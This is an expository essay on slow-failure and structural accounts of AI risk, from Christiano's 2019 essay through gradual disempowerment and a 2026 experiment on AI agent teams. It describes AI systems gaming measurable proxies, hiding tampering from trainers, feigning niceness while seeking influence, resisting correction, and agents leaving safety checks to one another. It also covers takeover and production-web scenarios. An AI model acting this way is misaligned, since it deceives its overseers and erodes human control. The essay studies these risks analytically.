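# Structural and Evolutionary Arguments About AI Risk, 2019–2024, and What They Anticipated of Gradual Disempowerment

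## The slow-failure story of 2019 and the argument of 2025

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently end human influence over the world by gradually replacing people in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed it under that name in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the idea is older. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano published a short online essay, *What failure looks like*, describing how humanity might lose its hold on the future without any single moment when everyone could agree that things had gone wrong. Slow-failure stories are accounts like this one, in which humans lose influence gradually and no single system suddenly seizes power. Several more appeared between 2019 and 2025, and Kulveit and colleagues cite most of them, so it is fair to ask how much of the 2025 argument other people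 had already made.

### Existential risk and alignment

All of these writers are worried about existential risk, a term that owes its standard meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom applied it to any outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition matters for slow failure, because people could survive, even in comfort, and still permanently lose most of what their future could have held. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom noted that most discussion had dealt with extinction alone, and described three other classes. Slow failure best fits the one he called "flawed realization", where civilization reaches technological maturity in a form that is bad and beyond repair.

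The contrast between sudden and gradual ruin was also there from the start. Bostrom's 2002 classification distinguished "bangs" from "whimpers", the same two words Christiano later used. In a bang, a disaster such as a badly programmed superintelligence causes extinction fairly quickly, while in a whimper, a civilization drifts gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have almost disappeared.

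In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its users want. The definition depends on what the system is trying to do, not how capable it is.

Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "aligned" to societal systems. In their sense, an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it serves the people who live under it. Machines and the institutions that use them can differ in alignment. If a company makes its money by cheating customers, its software might do exactly what the managers ask, and so be aligned with them, while the company remains badly aligned with everyone else.

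### The older picture of a sudden takeover

Before 2019 the best-known account of AI catastrophe was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). His scenario begins with accidents involving driverless trucks and military drones. Engineers improve the machines, accidents become rarer, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research team builds a generally intelligent system, tests it in a closed environment, sees only good behavior and releases it. Bostrom called what follows the "treacherous turn". A weak system with bad goals has reason to cooperate, because cooperation keeps it running and lets it grow, but it attacks once it is strong enough. Good test results are therefore poor evidence of safety, since a safe system and an unsafe one waiting until it is strong enough would both produce them.

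For the strike to succeed, the system needs a "decisive strategic advantage", a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world. Christiano already had doubts about this step when Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, led an online reading group through Bostrom's chapter on the subject. He commented that very fast changes in capability could confer such an advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

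In the interview with Filan, Christiano explained why he thought the fastest version, often called "foom", was unlikely. In that version, one AI improves itself and goes from having no noticeable effect on the world to effectively running it in less than a month. Suppose human researchers double the productivity of AI about once a year. Christiano argued that when AI systems first match those researchers, they amount to roughly one more team of the same size, so the next doubling still takes months. He added that by then AI would be among the most important industries in the world, with governments and competitors watching it closely.

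This disagreement is milder than it sounds, because Christiano also guessed that only one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labor obsolete. "Slow" in a slow-failure story means slow compared with a month, and either pace might be too fast for a legislature to respond.

### Getting what we can measure

Christiano's essay has two parts, and both describe what he thought would happen if people deployed AI widely without having solved intent alignment. He added that none of the concerns was new.

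The first part rests on a difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error is little use to someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no easy measure shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is a very strong form of trial and error, in which software improves against a score. It therefore widens a gap that institutions already have, between reported life satisfaction and a good life, or between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

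For example, a police department wants less crime, but it can only count the crimes that get into its records. At first the count is a reasonable stand-in for crime. Then the department ties promotions to it, and an officer can lower the count by preventing crimes or, often more easily, by keeping them out of the records.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, described this happening under CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and officers' activity. Cities became much safer at first, but officers later under-reported and misreported crimes to improve the figures. In one year reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was nearer 40%. With changes of that size, a city that started with 100 crimes, all reported, would have 60 crimes and 20 reports, so two-thirds of its crimes would be missing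 from the record. Clarke got the figures from a podcast, so they illustrate the problem better than they prove it.

People eventually caught the officers. Clarke feared that a machine learning system would be harder to catch because its workings are difficult to interpret. Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, disagreed in a comment under the post, arguing that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual employees with them need not make an institution more opaque. Shah allowed that replacing a whole institution with a single system probably would make it more opaque.

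Christiano expected that if machine learning ran the police, reported security would rise while the system hid its failures, suppressed complaints and eventually coerced citizens. He expected the same pattern in companies, where the measure would be profit, and in legislation, where it would be the appearance of solving problems. People would notice, and they would repair the measures, but only for a time.

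He answers Filan with the example of a warehouse AI that manages deliveries and tampers with the record of how long they take. The firm discovers this and adds the incident to the training data, labeled as bad. The system may learn to leave the records alone, but it may equally learn to keep evidence of tampering from the people who train it, since the data fit both lessons. The firm would naturally then judge the system over longer periods, which fixes every problem seen so far and leaves only those that take even longer to appear.

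People really do get richer for a while, which makes it hard to say that anything is wrong. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. The story ends in what Christiano called a "whimper", with human values only one of many forces shaping the world, and not an especially strong one.

Because nobody has to die in this part of the story, Clarke saw that it counts as an existential risk only if the loss is permanent. Several things could make it permanent. Any company or government that gave up AI would lose ground to rivals. Those who profit from the systems would lobby to keep them, and the official figures would look excellent because the systems optimize them. People would forget how to do the work themselves. The systems might also resist correction because it would lower their scores.

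Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were its only inhabitants. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, and by 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. The case shows how a series of sensible trades can lead to a loss of control. But the settlers had their own aims from the beginning, whereas the first part of Christiano's story requires only systems that optimize for a score. Clarke also thought the precedents were far from decisive.

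An early critic of the essay asked why it gave so much attention to measurability. Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, had other weaknesses in 2019. It needed enormous data sets and was poor at learning cause and effect. One could write a disaster story around either weakness. For example, a society might concentrate on questions with plentiful data and neglect national economies, which supply at most a few hundred yearly figures. The best reply is that researchers can expect to overcome those weaknesses, while the measurement problem comes from the way training works. A system learns from a signal that somebody managed to record. More data and a better grasp of causes will help it score higher on that signal, but won't by themselves bring the signal closer to what people wanted. This reply is persuasive, but it assumes that AI will not simply learn to do what people mean. Even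 those who give the reply think it might, though they consider this the most likely of all the hoped-for advances to fail.

### Patterns that seek influence

The second part of Christiano's essay is about what training might produce by accident. Training searches through a huge number of patterns of behavior and keeps the ones that score well. Suppose a few of these patterns tend to expand their own influence, as some bureaucracies and growth-obsessed companies do. While humans decide who gets influence, the best way to gain more is to perform well. The influence-seeking patterns would then score as well as the honest ones, so training would not remove them.

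Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking patterns. Many goals give a system some reason to seek influence, and the goal its designers intended is a narrow target, which suggests that such patterns could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so it may settle into doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that the patterns would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent them.

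Once present, they would be hard to root out. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the winning strategy. Human inspectors fall behind as the systems grow more capable, and automated inspectors may have the same flaw because they come from the same kind of training.

The "bang" comes when society depends so heavily on these systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few of them to fail. Those failures disrupt the conditions in which other systems operate, causing them to fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. Afterwards, humanity shares the world with powerful influence-seeking systems that it cannot get rid of. Christiano also sketched a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

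So only half of the 2019 essay describes a failure that is slow from beginning to end. The sudden failure in the other half differs from Bostrom's takeover because it spreads through many systems already in use across society, and no single machine needs a decisive advantage over everyone else.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that the fear does not fit what economists know about agents, the people we pay to act for us. Agents who can hide what they do will extract some extra pay and deliver less than they should, but economists have studied these losses at length and found nothing like a catastrophe. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed that research and concluded that the situations it covers are too unlike the AI scenarios for its findings to transfer easily, which weakens Hanson's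 reassurance without adding a new reason for alarm.

### The thesis of 2025 and the works in between

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only incrementally. People steer these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying to, because the systems depend on human work and cooperation and so have to serve people tolerably well. AI that replaces human labor and thought weakens both kinds of control. Losing influence in one area speeds up its loss in the others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape economic power. The result could be the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

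The clearest difference between the 2019 and 2025 accounts is whether intent alignment has to fail first. Christiano wrote about a world that had failed to solve it. Kulveit and colleagues argued that solving it would not be enough, because institutions could stop serving people in general even if each AI system did as its operators wished. Clarke came close to this argument in a 2020 footnote, worrying that the first part of Christiano's story could happen even with intent alignment solved, but left the possibility for another time. The two accounts are compatible, and EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* draws on both.

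In order of date, the main works are these:

- **February 2019:** Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add risks from "structure" to the familiar ones from accidents and misuse, a month before Christiano's essay.
- **March 2019:** Christiano publishes *What failure looks like*.
- **2020:** Andrew Critch and David Krueger, later one of the authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out a research agenda on human survival in a world of many AI systems.
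- **September 2020:** Allan Dafoe warns, in an essay on AI governance, that competition could erode human values.
- **2021:** Critch tells stories in which competition among automated companies squeezes people out.
- **2023:** Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favor selfish AI.
- **2023:** Critch and Stuart Russell classify societal-scale risks by who, if anyone, is responsible for them.
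- **2024:** Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts one decisive catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms.
- **2024:** Critch returns to the subject with a warning about industries that no longer need humans.
- **January 2025:** Kulveit and colleagues publish *Gradual Disempowerment*.

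## How AI can cause harm when no one is at fault

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their 2019 article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They wrote for policymakers and did not mention superintelligence.

At the time, analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into two groups. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse risk is harm from people using AI unethically, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, and to whoever took it. A government that thinks this way will train engineers and punish wrongdoers, but it may never ask why so many people were under pressure to take risks. They proposed also looking at "structure", meaning the environment in which people act and the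 incentives they face. Structural risk arises because AI changes those incentives, or because existing incentives push people to build and use AI dangerously.

### How AI changes incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe began with an analogy to the railways of 1914. European armies travelled by train, on timetables so tightly interlocked that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent account of the First World War, this helped to start and widen a conflict that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if that account is right, the railways made war more likely without any malfunction or misuse.

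Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is nuclear deterrence. A country deters a nuclear attack if it can still strike back afterward, so it needs missiles and submarines that an enemy cannot find and destroy. AI might help an enemy find them by making it easier to collect and process large amounts of data. Suppose two countries are in a crisis, and each suspects that the other could now destroy its forces in a first strike. Waiting becomes more dangerous, so each has a reason to escalate first, even if it only wants to defend itself, and each knows that the other has the same reason. If war followed, AI would have raised the risk of it even if neither side used AI weapons. They did not claim to know how plausible this scenario was.

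They saw a similar danger in cyber operations, where many analysts expected AI to help attackers more than defenders. States already feel pressure to break into each other's networks in advance, and a bigger advantage for attackers would increase that pressure.

Their economic examples take up only one sentence, but they are closer to the slow-failure stories. If AI favors companies that are already large, markets may become monopolies. If it makes machines a better bargain than workers, employers will replace workers. If it makes personal data easier to collect and sell, people will lose privacy. Each of these could happen even if the software works perfectly and every company stays within the law.

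### How incentives shape AI

Incentives also affect how safely people build AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the death a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

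Zwetsloot and Dafoe granted that more or better engineers might have helped. But the engineers would still have had careers to protect and rivals to beat. Legislatures, agencies and courts can ease this pressure within a country by binding every company to the same rules, but nobody has the authority to do that between countries. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said he thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. Military planners can therefore feel that they have to deploy a weapon even when they know it is prone to accidents.

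Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested deciding when structure matters by imagining that one agent behaves differently, so that a malicious user loses interest or a careless engineer takes care. If the risk would fall a lot, it makes sense to concentrate on that agent. If it would stay about the same, the risk comes mainly from the situation. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

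The result of this test depends on which harm is meant. If one determined person at Uber had kept the braking system enabled, that pedestrian might have lived, but the chance that some company would kill somebody while hurrying to show off its cars would have been almost the same. The test therefore works better for a class of events than for a single event, and people who disagree about whether a disaster was structural may be asking about different things.

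When the problem is structural, the remedy is to change many people's behavior together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that rival states had managed this before, "at least for a while", with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The qualification applies to the missile treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

### What competition does to human values

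In his 2020 essay on AI governance, Dafoe used the combustion engine as an example of how widely responsibility can spread. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving armored warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to blame any of these on one person or group.

Dafoe then extended the familiar point that developers in an intense race will be tempted to give up some safety if doing so lets them go faster. He argued that the same is true of any human value that conflicts with competitive performance. He suggested that global economic competition might already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. He feared that in the long run competition could multiply countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. He called this "value erosion", and he credited Bostrom, Christiano and Hanson with related ideas.

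One reader of the essay replied that competition does not always reduce safety. Parents pay extra for safe baby products, and carmakers advertise their safety records. When Ford first offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of buyers took it, so a manufacturer that left them out was giving customers what they wanted. On this view, competition does harm only when a product hurts third parties, as a dangerous AI would.

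Dafoe answered that he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, but only the aspects of safety that do not help anyone win. He defined competitive pressure as how much a little more effort would raise a competitor's chance of winning. If *p*(*x*) is its chance of winning with effort *x* while its rivals' efforts stay the same, the pressure on it is *p*′(*x*). This is zero in a lottery, and also for a company so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It is highest when rivals are nearly tied.

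For example, suppose a company values winning at 100 and a unit of effort spent on safety at 2. If it is far behind, moving that unit from safety to the race might raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. That gain is worth only 1, so the company keeps the safety work. In a close race, the same move might add five points, worth 5, so the company gives up the safety work even though it values winning and safety as much as it did before.

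Dafoe agreed that the race gets much worse when outsiders bear the risk, but in this example the company gives up something it values itself. Each competitor improves its chance of winning at the others' expense, so together they give up more to win than is good for them. Competition therefore erodes a value only where upholding it lowers a competitor's chance of winning. It is disputable whether this applies to privacy. The same reader attributed most of the loss of privacy to governments, which face less competition, and to consumers who traded it for cheaper services.

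### A taxonomy built on accountability

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tried to classify every way AI could harm a whole society. They used fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts from the event to avoid, such as a plane losing power, and divides its possible causes using questions whose answers cover every case. Critch and Russell started from societal-scale harm involving AI and asked up to five questions to divide its causes.

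1. Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, **diffusion of responsibility**.
2. If there is such a group, did it expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, **bigger than expected**. In one of their stories, over half of people in their twenties come to use a chatbot for personal advice. It tells whole groups of friends to get some distance from their sources of stress, and they leave their jobs and colleges together.
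3. If the creators expected a major impact, did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is Type 3, **worse than expected**. Here the story is about an email assistant that gets more approval from users when it makes them nervous, and so gradually teaches a large part of the population to distrust one another.
4. If they foresaw the risk, did they intend to hurt anyone? If not, the harm is Type 4, **willful indifference**. A company's automated testing finds that it gains users by causing problems that only its own products solve. Employees complain, but it never seems to be a convenient time to change a profitable strategy.
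5. If they did intend harm, were they mainly acting for a state? If not, the harm is Type 5, **criminal weaponization**. If they were, it is Type 6, **state weaponization**.

Critch and Russell admitted that it is easy to make a classification complete. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but reveal nothing useful. They thought a classification was useful only if it revealed new risks or suggested ways to prevent them. They chose to classify risks by accountability because it bears on where to look for emerging risks and which policies might work. For example, a company that did not foresee a danger may need better forecasts, while one that foresaw it and carried on needs a regulator.

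Types 2 to 6 all depend on what "the creators" expected or wanted, but several companies whose systems interact may have no shared expectations or wishes. Critch and Russell criticized an earlier taxonomy, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for assuming that each system's creators had a single intention. Their Type 1 is meant to avoid the same mistake by including every case in which questions about what the creators expected or wanted have no clear answer. The disadvantage is that these cases may have little else in common.

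### Harm without a responsible author

Critch and Russell's real-world example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010. Stock-trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell warned that this might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

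They also told a fictional story, "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism". Scientists publish an algorithm that answers questions about people from information that anyone can find or buy. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them begin to steal to meet basic needs. The police also use the algorithm, which directs them toward the unemployed because unemployment predicts property crime, and they make more arrests. News of the arrests spreads on social media, where the algorithm picks it up, and the people arrested become even harder to employ.

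The algorithm's predictions are more accurate at the end of the story than at the beginning, because acting on them has helped to make them true. An employer who checked the algorithm against arrest records would find that it worked well. Courts and regulators try to ban it but struggle to make a case against the use of public information. Critch and Russell argued that all of humanity could be disempowered in a similar way, and then described a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade with one another and need no people.

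In Critch and Russell's own story, the answer to the first question depends heavily on its wording. A particular group of scientists wrote the algorithm, so one could say that they were accountable and that the harm was merely bigger than they expected. Critch and Russell noticed this overlap when discussing Type 2, remarking that both stories already showed how a technology's effects can outgrow its creators' intentions once other people copy or modify it. The flash crash is ambiguous in the same way, because each trading algorithm had an owner but the combination of them did not. Whether an analyst finds an accountable group therefore often depends on whether they look at one program or the whole market.

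Critch and Russell cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe when they introduced Type 1, but the 2019 test does not quite measure accountability. In the Uber case, one company was plainly accountable, yet the pressures on it were structural. Conversely, no single firm caused the flash crash, but a stock exchange that halts trading whenever prices fall too quickly might prevent the next one by itself. A policymaker usually needs to know whose behavior to change, which is different from knowing whom to blame.

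Critch and Russell's remedies for Type 1 mostly involve monitoring the whole system. They compared algorithms to food. A meal may contain too little lead for the diner to notice, but years of such meals can damage the mental health of a population. Since no diner can detect this alone, the US Food and Drug Administration tests and classifies products, and shops have to keep records. Critch and Russell wanted similar regulation for algorithms, which had no such regulator in the United States in 2023.

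Critch and Russell also wanted at least one institution to oversee how algorithms behave and interact worldwide, because audits of individual companies would miss harms that no individual company causes. This institution would check whether humanity could still shut down or redirect "the algorithmic economy". Companies might have to report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money. Critch and Russell pointed to a proposal by Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, that would make companies report large AI projects, including clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips.

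Finally, they called for a new technical discipline that would draw on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory to make sense of such reports. It might begin with diagrams of how algorithms, companies and people affect one another, like the ones software engineers draw of large computer systems.

These proposals face the difficulty that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found between countries. Critch and Russell observed that if only Europe and California regulate algorithms, their laws may just determine where the harmful ones operate. They also suggested that a worldwide report on computing might go to the public, government agencies, an international organization or a professional body, but they didn't settle which. That choice matters because whoever could watch and redirect the algorithmic economy would have enormous power over everyone else.

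### Disputes over the categories

By 2022 "structural" had become a standard third label for AI risk, beside "accident" and "misuse". The legal paper *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed all three, with only a footnote to Zwetsloot and Dafoe for "structural". Some researchers thought a third label was not enough. Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the original division was itself harmful.

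Krueger expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them, as they would any technology whose harms fall on others. Calling a resulting disaster an "accident" would suggest that nobody could have seen it coming, when some of the people involved almost certainly had. "Misuse" would be wrong too, because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, though most people are selfish enough to accept a small risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger therefore thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like the risk from climate change.

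Rohin Shah replied that when people call a failure of a commercial product an accident, they often still blame the company, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. Shah thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organization did anything wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

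Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended part of the distinction between accident and misuse. He argued that newcomers often assume warnings about AI are about villains, so it helps to have a word for disasters that nobody intended. But he agreed that the two categories do not cover everything. Neither would fit a war in which two countries used AI systems that did as they were told and everyone died in the crossfire.

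Much of this argument is about blame, where Krueger's position is stronger than the usual slogan about structural risk. Harm is structural when correcting any one person's behavior would have changed little, even if hundreds of people behaved badly. "No one is at fault" is true only in the sense that no one person's fault was decisive.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper that Shah led and Dafoe co-authored, contains both ideas. It distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A summary chart describes structural risks as harms where no single agent is at fault. The main text defines them as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.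 The second definition is close to the 2019 test and more useful, because it does not clear anyone of blame.

Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of the paper's scope. They explained that each risk often needs its own remedy, and that these remedies often require new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to create. That is reasonable for a plan about technical research, but it means that a leading developer recognized the problem and left it for others to address.

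Krueger had recommended a primer on structural risk, Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), that is hard to reconcile with the claim that most existential risk is structural. The paper argues that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, so asking what share of existential risk is structural makes no more sense than asking what share of car crashes is economic. One can instead ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, or how much changing them would help. The paper allows that someone could define a category of mostly structural risks, though its boundaries would be vague.

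They did use the perspective to identify two groups of risks, which match the two directions of the 2019 article. "AI risks with structural causes" include the Uber crash and the spread of powerful language models because researchers gain prestige by publishing them. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" include a nuclear war between states that have lost confidence in their second-strike forces. Either group can overlap with accidents and misuse. For example, someone who uses a published model to spread lies is misusing it, but the prestige researchers gain from publishing helped make the model available.

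Clarke and Whittlestone had written that one could also describe the Uber crash as an accident, since the engineers showed some incompetence. A reader objected that the engineers must have known they were making the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed and doubted that the vocabulary was useful, saying it mostly added "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often all three. One could name each case after its main cause, but it is unclear what would make one cause the main one.

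The reader recommended a legal scale that runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accident. It would suit Krueger's purpose well because it distinguishes an engineer who switches off a brake from one who could not have known the brake was faulty. But it measures each person's fault individually, so it cannot account for the pressure that made many people reckless at once.

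Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised 2025) kept Clarke's two groups under new names and added a third. "Antecedent structural causes" come before the AI. For example, programmers customarily share their work openly, which can let people obtain powerful models and remove the safeguards. "Antecedent AI system causes" start with the technology, as when social media recommendation algorithms gradually change what users want to see.

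Kilian added "deleterious feedback loops", in which causes and effects keep strengthening each other. In one, companies release systems early to stay ahead, governments invest more for fear of losing to other countries, and the new money intensifies the race between companies. Kilian also traced a loop between China and the United States. China's policy of merging civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. A black market in chips followed, and China sped up its efforts to make its own.

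Feedback deserves this emphasis because it explains how small pressures can grow large, but it makes a poor third category. Kilian wrote that all structural risks involve feedback loops, and admitted that deciding which cause came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". The chip dispute could go in any of the three groups, depending on which event one treats as the start. After several attempts at classification, the 2019 question remains the most practical part of the idea, because one can use it to ask whether a particular proposal would reduce the risk.

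### AI agents that leave safety to one another

Most of the cases so far are historical, hypothetical or invented. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to AI agents, described the structural risks of these agents as still "mostly theoretical". Later that year, an experiment showed one way responsibility can diffuse.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that all ran on the same model. The experiments used five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no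 more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No agent could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if no one is treated by mistake. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, enough for half of the sepsis cases at best. The experiment therefore measured how the agents chose between saving lives and saving money.

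In one arrangement, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent, and the coding agents could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

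To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all of these less often than single agents. An agent responsible for one part might never run the whole program. If it did and saw a problem, it might decide that the problem was another agent's responsibility.

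Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than basic teams. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap shrank to 4 points, so these behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the original gap. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't prove the behaviors caused the gap, because they had assigned the teams at random but had only observed the behaviors.

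Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one agent safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the score by 26 points over the basic team, and adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32. The specification alone added 15 points but hardly affected testing or fixing. The researchers inferred that it made the agents more cautious within their own parts of the system.

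The other tasks gave weaker support. Teams again did worse when the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, but the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the overall difference, which was not a statistically significant result. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap, and newer models showed smaller or less consistent ones. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis result well but the recommender result poorly, and nobody yet knows whether it would explain much in teams built on other companies' models.

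The experiment also differs from Critch and Russell's Type 1, in which responsibility spreads among the people and companies that create the technology. In the experiment it spread among AI agents, while one company had made the model and one group of researchers had assembled the teams. If a hospital had used the program and patients had died, it would have been clear whom to ask. This also made the problem easy to fix, since the researchers could appoint a safety lead at any time.

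Commercial systems are starting to combine the two kinds. Anita Srinivasan (2026) described systems in which one AI agent receives a user's request, splits it up and passes the pieces to specialized agents, often from different companies. She argued that the liability rules now being developed still assume a single agent. The company running the first agent could name a safety lead for such a team of agents, but it could not give that lead the power to rewrite another company's software.

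## How competition hands control to machines

Critch introduced the production web before his taxonomy with Russell, in the blog post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The post tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" means that many powerful companies, states or AI systems exist side by side. Critch wanted readers to look beyond these companies, states and systems to robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue no matter who does each part of the work.

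Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still gets there. Critch noted that it may be easier to keep one friend out of the restaurant by persuading the whole group to go somewhere else than by persuading that friend alone. He suspected that AI is similar, and that aligning or shutting down one company's system might achieve little and might even be harder than changing the conditions all the companies work under.

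Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already suggested asking whether a risk would remain if one agent behaved differently. Critch thought they had paid too little attention to why it would remain. He explained this with the idea of a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures, as a thermostat turns the heating back on after someone opens a window. In a market, a company that automates less than its rivals loses business to them. It either catches up or closes, and the industry ends up about as automated as it would have been anyway.

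### The story of the production web

In Critch's first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing firms turn it into software that studies a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their job, including settling quarrels among the staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

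The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they begin trading heavily with one another. Some supply materials, some construct buildings, some run utilities, and a new kind of factory uses robots to build nearly anything. Together they form a production web that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

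People benefit at first because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Lawyers struggle to bring a case because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing something other than human welfare, their plants are well defended and people rely on the companies for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans can't survive.

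Critch then retold the story with the parts changed around, and every version ends in extinction. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate and keep pace, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, software organizations make deals by email, and early in their second year they are covering the Earth with factories.

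These retellings explain what Critch means by "robust", but he chose their endings himself, so they are not evidence that real economies are robust in this way. He credited an earlier source for part of the idea, the blogger Scott Alexander, whose 2016 term "ascended economy" describes a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops respecting human values.

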